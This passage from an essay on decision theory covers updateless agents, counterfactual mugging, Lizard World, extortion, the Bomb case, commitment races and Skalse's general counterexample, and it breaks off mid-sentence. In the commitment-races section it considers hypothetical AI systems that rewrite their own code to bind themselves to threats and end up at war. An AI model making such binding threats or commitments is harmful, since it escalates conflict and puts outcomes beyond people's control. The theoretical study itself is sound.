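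As with Nomega, only relative probabilities matter. If Lizard World is a million times less probable than Nesov's game, a reward of more than $4.95 billion is enough to outweigh the expected gain from paying in that game. But Nomega objects to only one act, whereas a broad prior can include lizards who reward any act. Some might reward agents that burn $100 of their wages every week on Earth. The agent would then burn the money, even though no predictor had played a part in anything it had encountered.

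### When an updateless agent does learn

UDT agents do respond to evidence, as the one with the red and green buttons did. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when they do and when they don't.

In this variant, Omega asks for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100 to an agent that would have handed over the $10. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent first watches some demonstration tosses. If it sees ten tosses, all heads, the probability that the next toss lands heads is 11/12.

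In Version A, Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same ten heads. Paying has an expected gain of 1/12 × $100, or $8.33, and an expected cost of 11/12 × $10, or $9.17. The UDT agent refuses, just as if it had updated on the demonstration. (The break-even probability of heads is 10/11.)

In Version B, Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would have handed over the $10. The agent's response to ten heads now affects what it receives after every other series of tosses. A UDT agent therefore pays the $10 after any number of heads.

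In Version B and Lizard World, unlike in Version A and the buttons case, the agent's response makes a difference in worlds where it would have observed something else.

### Heaven, hell and lizards

A commenter on Demski's essay asked whether other agents are any better off. A Bayesian who updates on everything might start out fairly sure that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat apples.

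Demski calls this the heaven/hell problem. He thinks that UDT agents have it too, and have the lizard problem on top of it. He lists three remedies for an updateful agent:

- **Evidence.** Each hypothesis about a god makes some observations more likely than others, so its probability changes as observations come in. A UDT agent uses only the prior probability.
- **Simplicity.** A prior that favours simple hypotheses should either count against such gods from the start or tie them to evidence in a sensible way. It does much less against lizards. They might reward behaviour in many worlds at once, in which case their description need not single out Earth.
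- **Feedback.** A teacher can correct the agent's estimates of how good its options are. This may teach an updateful agent to have sensible expectations, but it leaves the lizards' prior weight where it was.

Demski qualifies the second point. If utility has an upper limit, lizards who spread their rewards over many worlds have less to offer for good behaviour on Earth, which helps about as much as a lower prior would. But the lizards could avoid this problem by rewarding only agents that behave updatefully in every world.

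The apple example also shows a limit of the first remedy. If the god does nothing until people die, life looks the same whether or not the god exists, so evidence cannot lower the god's probability. Still, the apple-avoider is responding to a god that, for all it knows, is real, whereas the UDT agent could become certain that it does not live among lizards and would still do what they reward.

### Nosy neighbours

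The same thing can happen without lizards or rewards, when an agent is unsure what it ought to value. Demski gives an example in the comments on his essay and again in *Geometric UDT* (2025). People build a very powerful machine to carry out human values, which they have narrowed down to two possibilities they consider equally likely, puppies or rainbows. The machine will be able to tell which is right within three seconds of starting up. If people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows is worth 100 and one full of puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, which are harder to make, a universe full of puppies is worth 90 and one full of rainbows is worth nothing.

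The machine uses its prior to choose among four policies. Their values depend on whether we evaluate them under each hypothesis using only what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true.

| Policy | Each hypothesis counts its own world | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Puppies in both worlds | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 0.5 × (90 + 90) = 90 |
| Rainbows in both worlds | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100 |
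| Whatever people value in each world | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |
| The opposite in each world | 0 | 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95 |

In the first column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that. UDT recommends learning here, although it never updates. In the second column, the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the machine finds out. If people value puppies, the machine will know this after three seconds and still fill their universe with rainbows.

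Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbors", a name he credits to a colleague. They are coherent because a world can contain facts about other worlds, even though the puppy hypothesis applies only in puppy world, where there are no rainbow-world puppies to count. Somebody in puppy world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow world, or the truths of mathematics might include a description of it. Anyone who cares about patterns in a mathematical system, and not only about the copies running on actual computers, already has values of this sort. A predictor can produce the same effect. If Omega lives in puppy world, simulates rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies according to what the machine does there, the machine's behaviour in rainbow world matters in puppy world.

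In this example, the machine ignores what it learns only if the hypotheses are very nosy. Suppose each hypothesis gives what happens in the other world a fraction n of the weight it gives its own. Making rainbows everywhere is then worth 50 × (1 + n), while making what people value is still worth 95, so the machine ignores what it learns only if n is above 0.9. This threshold is the value of puppies divided by the value of rainbows, so it would be 0.1 if puppies were worth only 10.

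One commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought that making rainbows everywhere was correct. If neither hypothesis distinguishes between the worlds, there is no point in finding out which world this is, and rainbows take fewer resources. Demski agrees if the even odds mean that people actually want a half-and-half mixture. He disagrees if people have definite values and merely don't know what they are, because the policy then risks a disaster that the machine could easily have avoided. He admits that on his view the machine won't always choose the option it explicitly estimates to have the highest expected value. The commenter's position is more orthodox, and anyone who holds it will see nosy neighbours as an ordinary case of accepting a loss in one world for a bigger gain in another.

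### Sensible priors and opposite lizards

The commenter who raised the apple example also suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods and lizards little probability. On this view, the difficulty is a philosophical one about what a prior should contain and has little to do with learning.

Another commenter replied that opposite lizards may cancel out, as opposite predictors were supposed to. Demski, who had written that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably not learn, answered, "You're right, I was overstating there." He still doubts that everything cancels. He now claims that, unless somebody designs the prior to avoid the problem, there will probably be many situations in which imaginary worlds influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does.

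The weaker claim is still serious, because exact cancellation is as hard to establish for lizards as it was for Nomega and Yes-mega. Suppose some lizards have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and offer $10 million, and their opposites offer the same but are 1 per cent less probable. The difference is worth $100, which is enough to settle any everyday decision with less at stake. If an updateful agent and a UDT agent then make observations that are 1,000 times more likely on Earth than in either of the other worlds, the difference shrinks to about 10 cents for the updateful agent but stays at $100 for the UDT agent.

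### Making the agent face facts

Demski considers two ways of getting a UDT agent to learn. One is to have it update after a delay. The agent applies UDT with a prior updated on everything it observed up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward without limit. He calls this condition Eventual Learning. For instance, with a lag of ten years, the agent could pay any Omega that had just tossed a coin, but it would stop obeying lizards ten years after its observations had ruled them out.

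The effect is easiest to see if Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss, which landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 every week to an agent that would have kept paying after tails. Each week's deal looks as good as the first when judged by the prior, so a UDT agent pays forever and has given away $10,000 after a hundred weeks. An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning stops paying once its prior reflects that the coin landed tails. Demski expected this example to make readers uneasy about UDT, but several commenters were content to keep paying, and he came to think Lizard World was more persuasive.

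The drawback of delayed updating is that, before the toss, the agent would have wanted to bind itself never to stop. It therefore has the same reason to rewrite itself as other updateful agents. Demski does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning, and uses it mainly to show how far UDT is from meeting it.

The other way is to keep UDT and allow only priors that limit the links between worlds, so that no lizard can go on rewarding the agent's behaviour on Earth indefinitely. An imaginary critic in the essay objects that reality may contain links without these limits, and that an agent that assumes otherwise is deluding itself. Demski grants for the sake of argument that nothing in reality forbids Lizard Worlds. He compares the restriction to learning theory's usual assumption that no single mistake is fatal, which is false but needed to prove anything about exploration.

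*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a later review posted under the essay, accepts that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. The reviewer proposes that agents keep to their prior about physical facts and learn about logical ones. The reviewer believes that a learning guarantee of this kind would imply something like Eventual Learning, but has not proved it.

### Revising the prior

A third possibility is to leave the agent updateless but let it correct its prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes this for agents that have failed to think of a hypothesis. The hypothesis is missing from such an agent's prior altogether, which is different from the agent being uncertain about it.

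A closed-minded agent that discovers a new possibility ignores it and keeps to its plan. This may be foolish, or even impossible if the agent has discovered that its planned move is illegal. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities it should have assigned at the start if it had known of the possibility, and adopts the policy that is best under those probabilities. It does not condition on the evidence that brought the possibility to mind.

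The example is a game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor drive towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going ("dare"). The predictor moves first and Alice sees his move. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves after he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy and responds in his own interest. He swerves if she would dare whatever he did, and dares if she would swerve when he dares. A "crazy" predictor always dares. Let c be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

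| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value | If c = 0.05 | If c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10c | −0.5 | −2 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should always dare if c is below 0.1 and be ready to swerve if it is higher.

Suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She expects every predictor to swerve, so she plans always to dare. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. She swerves if she decides that c should have been 0.2, but keeps going if she decides that it should have been 0.05. In the second case she can infer that she is about to crash, since a normal predictor would have foreseen her policy and swerved. An updateful agent would swerve and lose 1, but open-minded Alice loses 10, because daring was the better policy by the prior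 she now thinks she should have had.

### Optimal or unexploitable

Macé and colleagues want an open-minded agent to be ex-ante optimal and unexploitable. An agent is ex-ante optimal if, whenever it thinks of something new, it switches to the best policy still open to it, judged from the starting point by its revised prior. An agent is exploitable if an adversary can gain by making it aware of something and the policy it then adopts does worse against that adversary than its old one would have.

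With c at 0.2, Alice cannot both follow the ex-ante optimal policy and stop a normal predictor from gaining by it. That policy is to swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors. A normal predictor foresees this and dares, which makes her think of them. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas her old policy would have got her 0. She can deny him this gain only by daring regardless, but under her revised prior that policy is worth −2, compared with −1 for swerving.

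The proposal therefore comes in two versions. In the first, the agent always switches to the ex-ante optimal policy and accepts that others may sometimes exploit it. In the second, it switches only if doing so would not make it exploitable, and otherwise keeps its old policy. Macé and colleagues prefer the first version, which does better in this example. By being exploitable, Alice loses 1 with probability 0.8 but avoids losing 9 with probability 0.2, for an expected net gain of 1. They leave open when an agent of the first kind would want to make itself closed-minded, which it might if other agents found a fixed policy easier to predict.

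### An agent that has never heard of Nomega

Suppose an agent assigns a prior probability of 60 per cent to Omega and 40 per cent to there being no predictor. It intends to pay. Then it reads about Nomega, which it had never imagined.

The agent needs a rule for making room for Nomega in its prior. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular idea among philosophers, keeps the old hypotheses in their old proportions. If Nomega gets 20 per cent, Omega then gets 48, which is 2.4 times as much, and the agent still pays. If Nomega gets 25 per cent, Omega gets 45, only 1.8 times as much, and the agent refuses. The answer changes when Nomega's share reaches about 23 per cent, but reverse Bayesianism gives no way to set that share. Macé and colleagues also report other philosophers' objection that a new possibility can affect the relative probabilities of the old ones. They treat the method of setting priors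 as something their theory needs but does not supply.

Merely thinking of Nomega, without learning anything about whether it exists, may be enough to reverse the agent's policy. Revising the prior in this way helps an agent whose prior left something out, and it relaxes the condition in *Embedded Agency* that the earlier self must foresee every situation. An agent that had never imagined Omega could hear the rules, decide what probability Omega should have had, and pay. If Omega's prediction allowed for this reasoning, the agent would also have received the $10,000 after heads. But the agent can do nothing about a predictor that rewards agents for what they would have done in ignorance.

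But thinking of new possibilities does not solve the problem of the lizards, which arises because the agent's prior already includes them. If anything, an open-minded agent acquires the problem when it first hears about Lizard World.

Demski therefore extends the idea to cover changes to the prior that come from "philosophy", meaning reflection on how to set priors. One of the proposal's originators had raised this possibility in the comments. Demski argues that people do not know exactly what prior they endorse, so they should be free to change it as they find out. An agent might conclude on reflection that it should never have given Lizard World a probability of 50 per cent. Another commenter objected that nobody can tell in advance which revisions are safe, since some being might punish agents for revising their priors. Demski answers that theorists can assume revisions are safe to get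 clean results, so long as the resulting theory still behaves fairly sensibly when the assumption fails.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* is Demski's attempt at a definite rule. It treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a negotiation, so that one cannot override the rest just because it is probable or high-paying. His 2024 essay had already applied the idea to the returning Omega. Suppose the agent has $500, and Omega will ask for $100 five times based on a single coin toss. An agent that pays k times ends up with $500 + k × $10,000 after heads and $500 − k × $100 after tails. The agent chooses the k that makes the product of these two amounts largest, so it pays twice and then stops (20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, against 6,100,000 for three payments).

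The later proposal works in three steps. Divide the prior into hypotheses. Work out what each could expect if the agent followed an updateful policy, which serves as the fallback if there is no agreement. Then choose the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over the fallback, leaving none of them worse off. (A commenter noticed that the formula needs this last condition, since two losses also multiply to a positive number.)

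With the nosy neighbours, the fallback is to make whatever people value in each world. Making more rainbows would mean making fewer puppies, so the machine cannot improve on the fallback for both hypotheses and will not fill both worlds with rainbows. Under the original prior, it therefore gets 95 units instead of 100. Demski says the policy still maximises expected utility under some prior, which he calls the fair prior to distinguish it from the agent's honest one.

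Under the rule, the agent also ignores lizards who want it to burn its wages, because burning them would leave the Earth hypothesis below its fallback. But the rule is less helpful with Omega. An updateful agent refuses to pay, so refusal is the fallback. If Omega's whole game counts as one hypothesis and there are no others, the agent pays, because paying raises that hypothesis's value from $0 to $4,950. If Nomega is added as a second hypothesis, however improbable, paying would lower the value of that hypothesis from $10,000 to $0, so the agent has to refuse unless it can make up the loss under that hypothesis in some other way. Demski's original lizards can block a change from the fallback in the same way, because they reward the fallback itself. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, the agent refuses even without Nomega, because paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis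 and gains nothing there.

Demski acknowledges a related weakness. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to policies, no policy benefits both. At least one gain is then zero, so the product is zero, and the rule gives a policy that is better under every other hypothesis the same score as one that improves nothing. If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, there are no agreed improvements. He suggests requiring agreement only from a large enough coalition of hypotheses, but has not worked this out.

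### Proofs and conjectures

Demski's summary page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists nothing on the subject later than *Geometric UDT*. One example is enough to show that optimality and unexploitability can conflict, so that result is established. *Geometric UDT* is a proposal, and Demski has not proved that an agent using it learns.

The theorems so far concern whether a UDT agent would want to remain a UDT agent. This matters because the main argument against updating is that an agent that updates has reason to rewrite itself. In 2024 Demski knew of no proof that a UDT agent lacks such a reason. The following year, Demski and colleagues sketched some proofs, which they describe as preliminary.

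The simplest argument covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, when a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and not on whether the agent rewrote itself to produce it. For any policy that involves rewriting, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. The two policies have the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

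A harder theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time without knowing what it will do later. It needs five assumptions, including that each act of self-modification changes only one response. Another assumption comes close to requiring the agent to know how good its next chess move will be before it has found the move. One commenter on the 2024 essay had doubted that such results would hold for realistic agents, because an agent's later decisions may be correlated with things that its earlier decisions are not correlated with. The earlier agent would then not want the later one to act on those correlations. Demski replied that any theorem of this kind needs assumptions that rule the problem out, and that the useful question is how much one has to assume.

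None of these results depends on the prior being good. An agent with Lizard World in its prior would also expect to gain nothing by rewriting itself, provided the lizards judge only its outward behaviour. Demski suspected in 2024 that an agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself out of ignorance, and this may still be true of agents that cannot do the full calculation.

Demski and colleagues expect the prior to be worst for those agents. Before an agent with limited computing power has had time to think, its beliefs can be almost anything, and a UDT agent would be bound by them. They want such an agent to behave as if it had updated on the results of its later thinking whenever that would benefit it, as it does with the coin in Version A. When the agent has only been thinking, they treat its full list of beliefs as its observation, using an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat.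 The agent must also be able to reason sensibly about what would follow from each response it might give. They conjecture that a few further conditions on its beliefs would make a version of UDT workable for it and lead to a more realistic theorem.

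## Refusing threats: a policy that helps against some predictors and hurts against others

Extortionists are known to exist, so an agent can't expect a sensible prior to give them almost no weight, as it might hope for Nomega and the generous lizards, which nobody has met. Some extortionists study their victims and threaten only those they expect to pay, while others threaten everybody. A policy of refusing to pay keeps the selective ones away, but an agent that follows it will suffer whenever it meets an indiscriminate one.

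### The threshold for refusing

Suppose that paying costs the agent c and that an executed threat costs it h, a larger sum. A share u of potential extortionists are indiscriminate. The others are selective, and to begin with their forecasts are perfect. All of them carry out the threat if the agent refuses, and go away for good if it pays. The expected cost per potential extortionist is then:

Paying: c

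Refusing: u × h

An agent with a policy of paying is threatened by every extortionist and hands over c each time, while one that refuses is threatened only by the indiscriminate ones and loses h each time. Refusing is therefore better when u, the fraction of extortionists who are indiscriminate, is less than c/h.

If c is $100 and h is $1,000, the agent should refuse when u is below 10 per cent. The last column of the table shows a ruinous threat.

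| Indiscriminate share (u) | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing if h = $1,000 | Cost of refusing if h = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $100 | $0.05 | $50 |
| 5% | $100 | $50 | $50,000 |
| 10% | $100 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 20% | $100 | $200 | $200,000 |

When h is $1,000,000, refusing is better only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 extortionists are indiscriminate.

Forecasting errors lower the threshold further. If a selective extortionist misjudges its victim with probability e, an agent that refuses receives a threat with probability u + (1 − u) × e, and an agent that pays receives one with probability u + (1 − u) × (1 − e). With c at $100 and h at $1,000, an error rate of 5 per cent lowers the threshold from 10 per cent to about 4.8 per cent. Empty threats raise the threshold. If extortionists carry out only half their threats, refusing costs half as much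 on average and the threshold doubles.

An agent can estimate u from police records or the experience of other victims before it settles on a policy, but no one can make a similar estimate for Nomega. If selective extortionists never make mistakes, an agent with a policy of refusing knows, when it receives a threat, that the extortionist is indiscriminate and that refusing will cost $900 more than paying. CDT and EDT agents then pay. A UDT agent whose prior estimate of u is below 10 per cent refuses, for the same reason that it gives Omega $100 after tails.

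Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents resist extortion, but one of their examples, XOR Blackmail, doesn't involve this trade-off. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost its owner $1,000,000. She sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house is clean and she expects the owner to pay, or if it has termites and she expects the owner to refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying is evidence that the house is clean. CDT and FDT agents refuse. The predictor doesn't harm owners who refuse, so refusing saves $1,000 whenever the house is clean and never makes termites more likely. An owner can see this without estimating how many such predictors there are.

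### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a thought experiment, Bomb, in which refusing to pay is fatal. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor forecast the choice by simulating the agent, and she put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, she explains that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its actions again.

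CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, since the simulation would then have taken Left too and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Let D be the sum the agent would give up to avoid this death. The expected costs of the two policies are:

Right: $100

Left: D × 10⁻²⁴

Left is the cheaper policy unless D is more than $10²⁶. If D is $10 million, the risk in Left costs far less than a trillionth of a cent. This calculation includes no indiscriminate predictors, so the tiny error rate takes the place of u.

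MacAskill objects that FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well, which would answer the reply that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of these things. A UDT agent already breaks the principle when it hands Omega $100 after the coin lands tails. Bomb has the same structure, but the agent loses its life instead of $100, which makes the policy much harder to accept.

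The verdict also depends on what the simulated agent saw. Suppose it saw an empty Left box and no note. Then taking Left when it is visibly empty and Right when Left holds a bomb is a better policy than always taking Left or always taking Right. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the bomb out. If she mistakenly puts it in, the agent takes Right, pays $100 and lives. MacAskill's objection therefore needs a counterfactual predictor, who forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note.

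### Ransomware

Armstrong argued in 2026 that Bomb is an ordinary extortion problem. He compared it to ransomware, software that keeps a company's data encrypted until the company pays.

| Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| The predictor | An extortionist who forecasts how the company will respond |
| Putting the bomb in Left and leaving a note | Encrypting the data and leaving a demand |
| Taking Right for $100 | Paying $100 and recovering the data |
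| Taking Left with the bomb in it | Refusing to pay and losing the data |

Armstrong adds the assumption that a refusal leaves the extortionist worse off too, for example through a wasted attack, bad publicity or trouble with the police. The extortionist therefore attacks if it expects the company to pay, and not otherwise. MacAskill's predictor follows the same rule, but MacAskill gives her no motive for it.

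Under this assumption, a company that follows FDT almost never suffers an attack. Once in a trillion trillion times, the extortionist misjudges the company, which refuses and takes the loss. Armstrong accepts that loss because the policy does well in every other case.

The added assumption matters a great deal, because it gives the extortionist a reason to be selective. Suppose a refusal costs the extortionist k. If it thinks the company will pay with probability π, an attack is worth:

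π × $100 − (1 − π) × k

If k is $300, the extortionist attacks only companies that it thinks are more than 75 per cent likely to pay. If k is $1, a chance of about 1 per cent is enough. An extortionist with such low costs has no reason to spend more than $1 per company finding out which ones would refuse, so it may as well attack them all. Armstrong's extortionist resembles a gang that plans each attack carefully. Criminals who send the same program to a million addresses are more like the extortionist who attacks everyone, and a company that expects to face many of them may do better to pay.

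### Judging the act or the policy

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a blackmailer who knows of an indiscretion that would ruin the agent if revealed, and who asks for a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The agent is certain it will never face a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers seldom approach agents who would refuse. He considers this irrelevant because the agent can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

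Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", because neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. Defenders of refusal reply that one should judge the whole policy, including the occasions when no blackmailer came. Armstrong doesn't think the word "rational" settles the matter. He sees the disagreement as one of the oldest disputes in game theory, over whether to honour a commitment that is no longer in one's interest.

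The two sides disagree about fewer cases than this suggests. Suppose ruin would cost the agent $1,000,000 and the blackmailer misjudges one person in 1,000. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 on average and a policy of paying costs about $1, so an agent that judges by policy should pay too. Refusing becomes the better policy only when the blackmailer's error rate is below about one in a million and practically no blackmailers threaten people indiscriminately, since indiscriminate threats have the same effect as errors.

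Anyone who defends refusal is therefore claiming that nearly all actual extortionists would leave a known refuser alone. Schwarz's argument for paying doesn't depend on any such claim, because the agent already faces a demand. He does consider the wider population when he asks which kind of agent does better over a lifetime. He grants that blackmailers will seldom approach agents known to follow FDT, but points out that somebody might set out to punish those agents.

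Schwarz adds that an engineer who wants an agent to refuse blackmail does not have to give it FDT, because a CDT agent with enough pride will also refuse. In the $100 example, it refuses if defying the extortionist is worth more than $900 to it, and selective extortionists who know this will leave it alone. Indiscriminate extortionists will threaten it anyway, and each will cost it $1,000. If the engineer cares only about the agent's money, pride is worth building in when u is below 10 per cent, so the engineer still has to estimate u.

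*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a middle position on Bomb. It treats the reason for taking Left as outside decision theory, similar to cooperating with one's past self, and claims that this view is less counterintuitive and leads to the same choices. An agent could then admit that Right is better for it now and still take Left, as people sometimes keep promises they would now be better off breaking. But its past self would have wanted it to take Left only if that self expected extremely reliable predictors, so the agent still has to decide what its past self should have expected.

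### Commitment races

So far u has been fixed, but extortionists can change it, and each side does better if it commits to a policy before the other does. Suppose c and h are again $100 and $1,000, and victims adopt whichever policy is better given u. If more than 10 per cent of extortionists bind themselves to threaten everyone, victims do best to pay, and all the extortionists collect. If the victims first bind themselves to refuse, an indiscriminate extortionist earns nothing and loses something each time a victim refuses, so it has a reason to stop.

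*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a general problem for agents that choose only by expected consequences. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be too great. In the game of Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver can then only swerve or crash.

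Kokotajlo notes that whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other's commitments when it chooses, not on clock time. A driver who can foresee that the other will throw away the steering wheel tomorrow has to take this into account today. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other.

Two agents that make commitments without knowing about each other may make ones that cannot both succeed. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have got. Because their standards differ, they go to war when they meet years later.

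For example, suppose A and B get nothing if they fight. If they agree, A can have up to 50 units while B has 100, and every further unit for A takes two from B. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 67. If B has committed to fight unless it gets its Nash share, and A has committed to fight unless it gets its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, no division satisfies both, and each regards the other as the bully.

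Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see this coming and make more sensible commitments. He replies that they would all benefit from learning more first, but that each of them gains by committing early. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Fortunately, she couldn't bind herself to do it. He worries that AI systems able to rewrite their own code could make such commitments, though he isn't certain the problem is big.

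### Whether updateless agents escape the race

A UDT agent doesn't need to commit itself in advance, because it already acts on the policy it would have committed to. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that this does not end commitment races.

Suppose two updateless drivers play Chicken with Alice's payoffs: 0 for daring while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other dares, and −10 for a crash. As in Alice's case, always daring is better than being ready to swerve if the other driver is more than 90 per cent likely to give way. If each driver starts out 95 per cent sure that the other will give way, each expects to get −0.5 by daring. Daring is therefore the best policy by each driver's own prior, so both dare and both get −10.

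Soto argues that an agent can't escape the problem by learning everything it can and deciding afterwards which information to use. If that decision depends on the information, other agents can exploit the dependence, and otherwise the agent is back to relying on its prior.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that updatelessness has never meant fearing information. An updateless agent learns freely and responds to each discovery as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody punishes it for knowing things. Soto accepts this description but argues that the past self must decide in advance which discoveries should affect the agent's behaviour. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and he has seen no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would end up with compatible priors.

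Another commenter was unsure how updateless agents could race at all, since an agent that works out its decision only discovers what it was always going to decide. Soto agrees that the answer is in some sense already fixed, but neither agent knows the answer while still thinking. An agent may believe that settling on a daring policy makes the other more likely to swerve, which gives it a reason to stop thinking early.

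The most concrete reply was that an agent should first offer to coordinate, for example by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver has committed to daring, the agent should sometimes dare too, often enough to make the other driver regret refusing the offer. With these payoffs, the coin toss is worth −0.5 to each driver. Refusing the toss and daring is worth −10 times the probability that the agent dares, so a probability slightly above 5 per cent makes refusing worse than accepting.

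Against a driver who dares regardless, the agent gets about −1.45 with this deterrent, compared with −1 for always swerving. If everyone else accepts the toss, the deterrent is worthwhile as long as fewer than about 53 per cent of drivers dare regardless. Soto likes the idea but asks why the other driver should accept this notion of fairness, when it could instead punish anyone whose notion differs from its own.

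Another commenter favoured a compromise like the one in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, in which agents update on their own calculations but not on what they observe. Thinking would then never leave them worse off by their own standards, so they would have no reason to commit before thinking. The commenter accepts that such an agent would lose money if Omega replaced its coin with a mathematical fact. Soto doubts that there is a sharp distinction between calculation and observation, and expects that some agents would ignore the distinction if they thought committing early would give them an advantage.

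One participant concluded that the problem comes from game theory and has little to do with updatelessness. Soto largely agrees that there is a fundamental obstacle, but he thinks practical measures suited to the agents who actually exist could make it much smaller.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first proposed that an artificial superintelligence could resist pressure from another by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap slightly, the proposal can keep the overlap from turning into a disaster. In the bargaining example above, meeting A's demand would leave B about 33 units short of its own demand, a third of the most B could hope to get.

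## Why no decision theory does best against every predictor

Whether an agent should refuse to pay extortionists depends on which kinds of extortionist exist. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, argues that no decision theory can guarantee that its followers never do worse than followers of another theory, whatever kinds exist. The paper gives a recipe for constructing, for any theory, a problem where some rival does better.

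### A problem for any theory

We'll call the theory XDT. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either one but not both. Whoever set up the boxes worked out beforehand what XDT recommends in this problem. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it, and contains $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows all this.

Skalse assumes that an acceptable theory always permits at least one option, which leaves three cases.

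| What XDT permits | Opaque box | XDT's follower gets | A rival can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

When XDT permits only one box, a rival theory that recommends the other box earns $1,000 more. When XDT permits either box, a follower may take the transparent box and tie with the rival, but another may take the empty one, so following XDT does not guarantee doing as well as everybody else. Adding a rule to XDT requiring the transparent box in this problem would create a new theory, and the recipe would produce a new problem for it.

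FDT belongs in the top row. An FDT agent sees that if its decision procedure chose the opaque box, that box would be empty, so it takes the $1,000. A CDT agent that understands FDT can take the $2,000 when offered the same boxes.

In the version built around CDT, if CDT permits only the transparent box, the opaque box is full and CDT should recommend the opaque box. But if CDT permits the opaque box, that box is empty and CDT should recommend the transparent one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a similar instability, in which Death will be waiting in whichever of two cities he predicts a traveller will choose. On some causalists' accounts, the traveller deliberates until neither city looks better. A CDT agent similarly indifferent between the boxes would be permitted to take either, which puts CDT in the bottom row.

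A theory's recommendation may also depend on the agent's prior, as UDT's does. Skalse's recipe can allow for this by filling the opaque box only if the theory forbids agents with that particular prior from taking it. Choosing a better prior over predictors therefore doesn't avoid such problems, because someone can build one around that prior too.

The person who fills the boxes only has to compute what XDT permits, which must be possible if agents can use XDT at all. This person doesn't have to predict the agent, or even know who the agent will be. So the objection some raise to Newcomb's problem, that people can't be predicted accurately, doesn't apply here. Neither does the objection that one-boxers and two-boxers find different amounts of money waiting for them, because these boxes hold the same amounts for everybody.

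### Three ways to answer Skalse

One response is to exclude the problem as unfair, but this requires a principle, and the obvious ones do not apply. The problem can be won, since one of the boxes always contains more than an XDT agent is sure to get. It also does not pay agents according to the theory they follow, since a CDT agent and an FDT agent who take the same box from the same table get the same amount.

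Another response is to deny that XDT's follower and its rival face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two situations can be equivalent:

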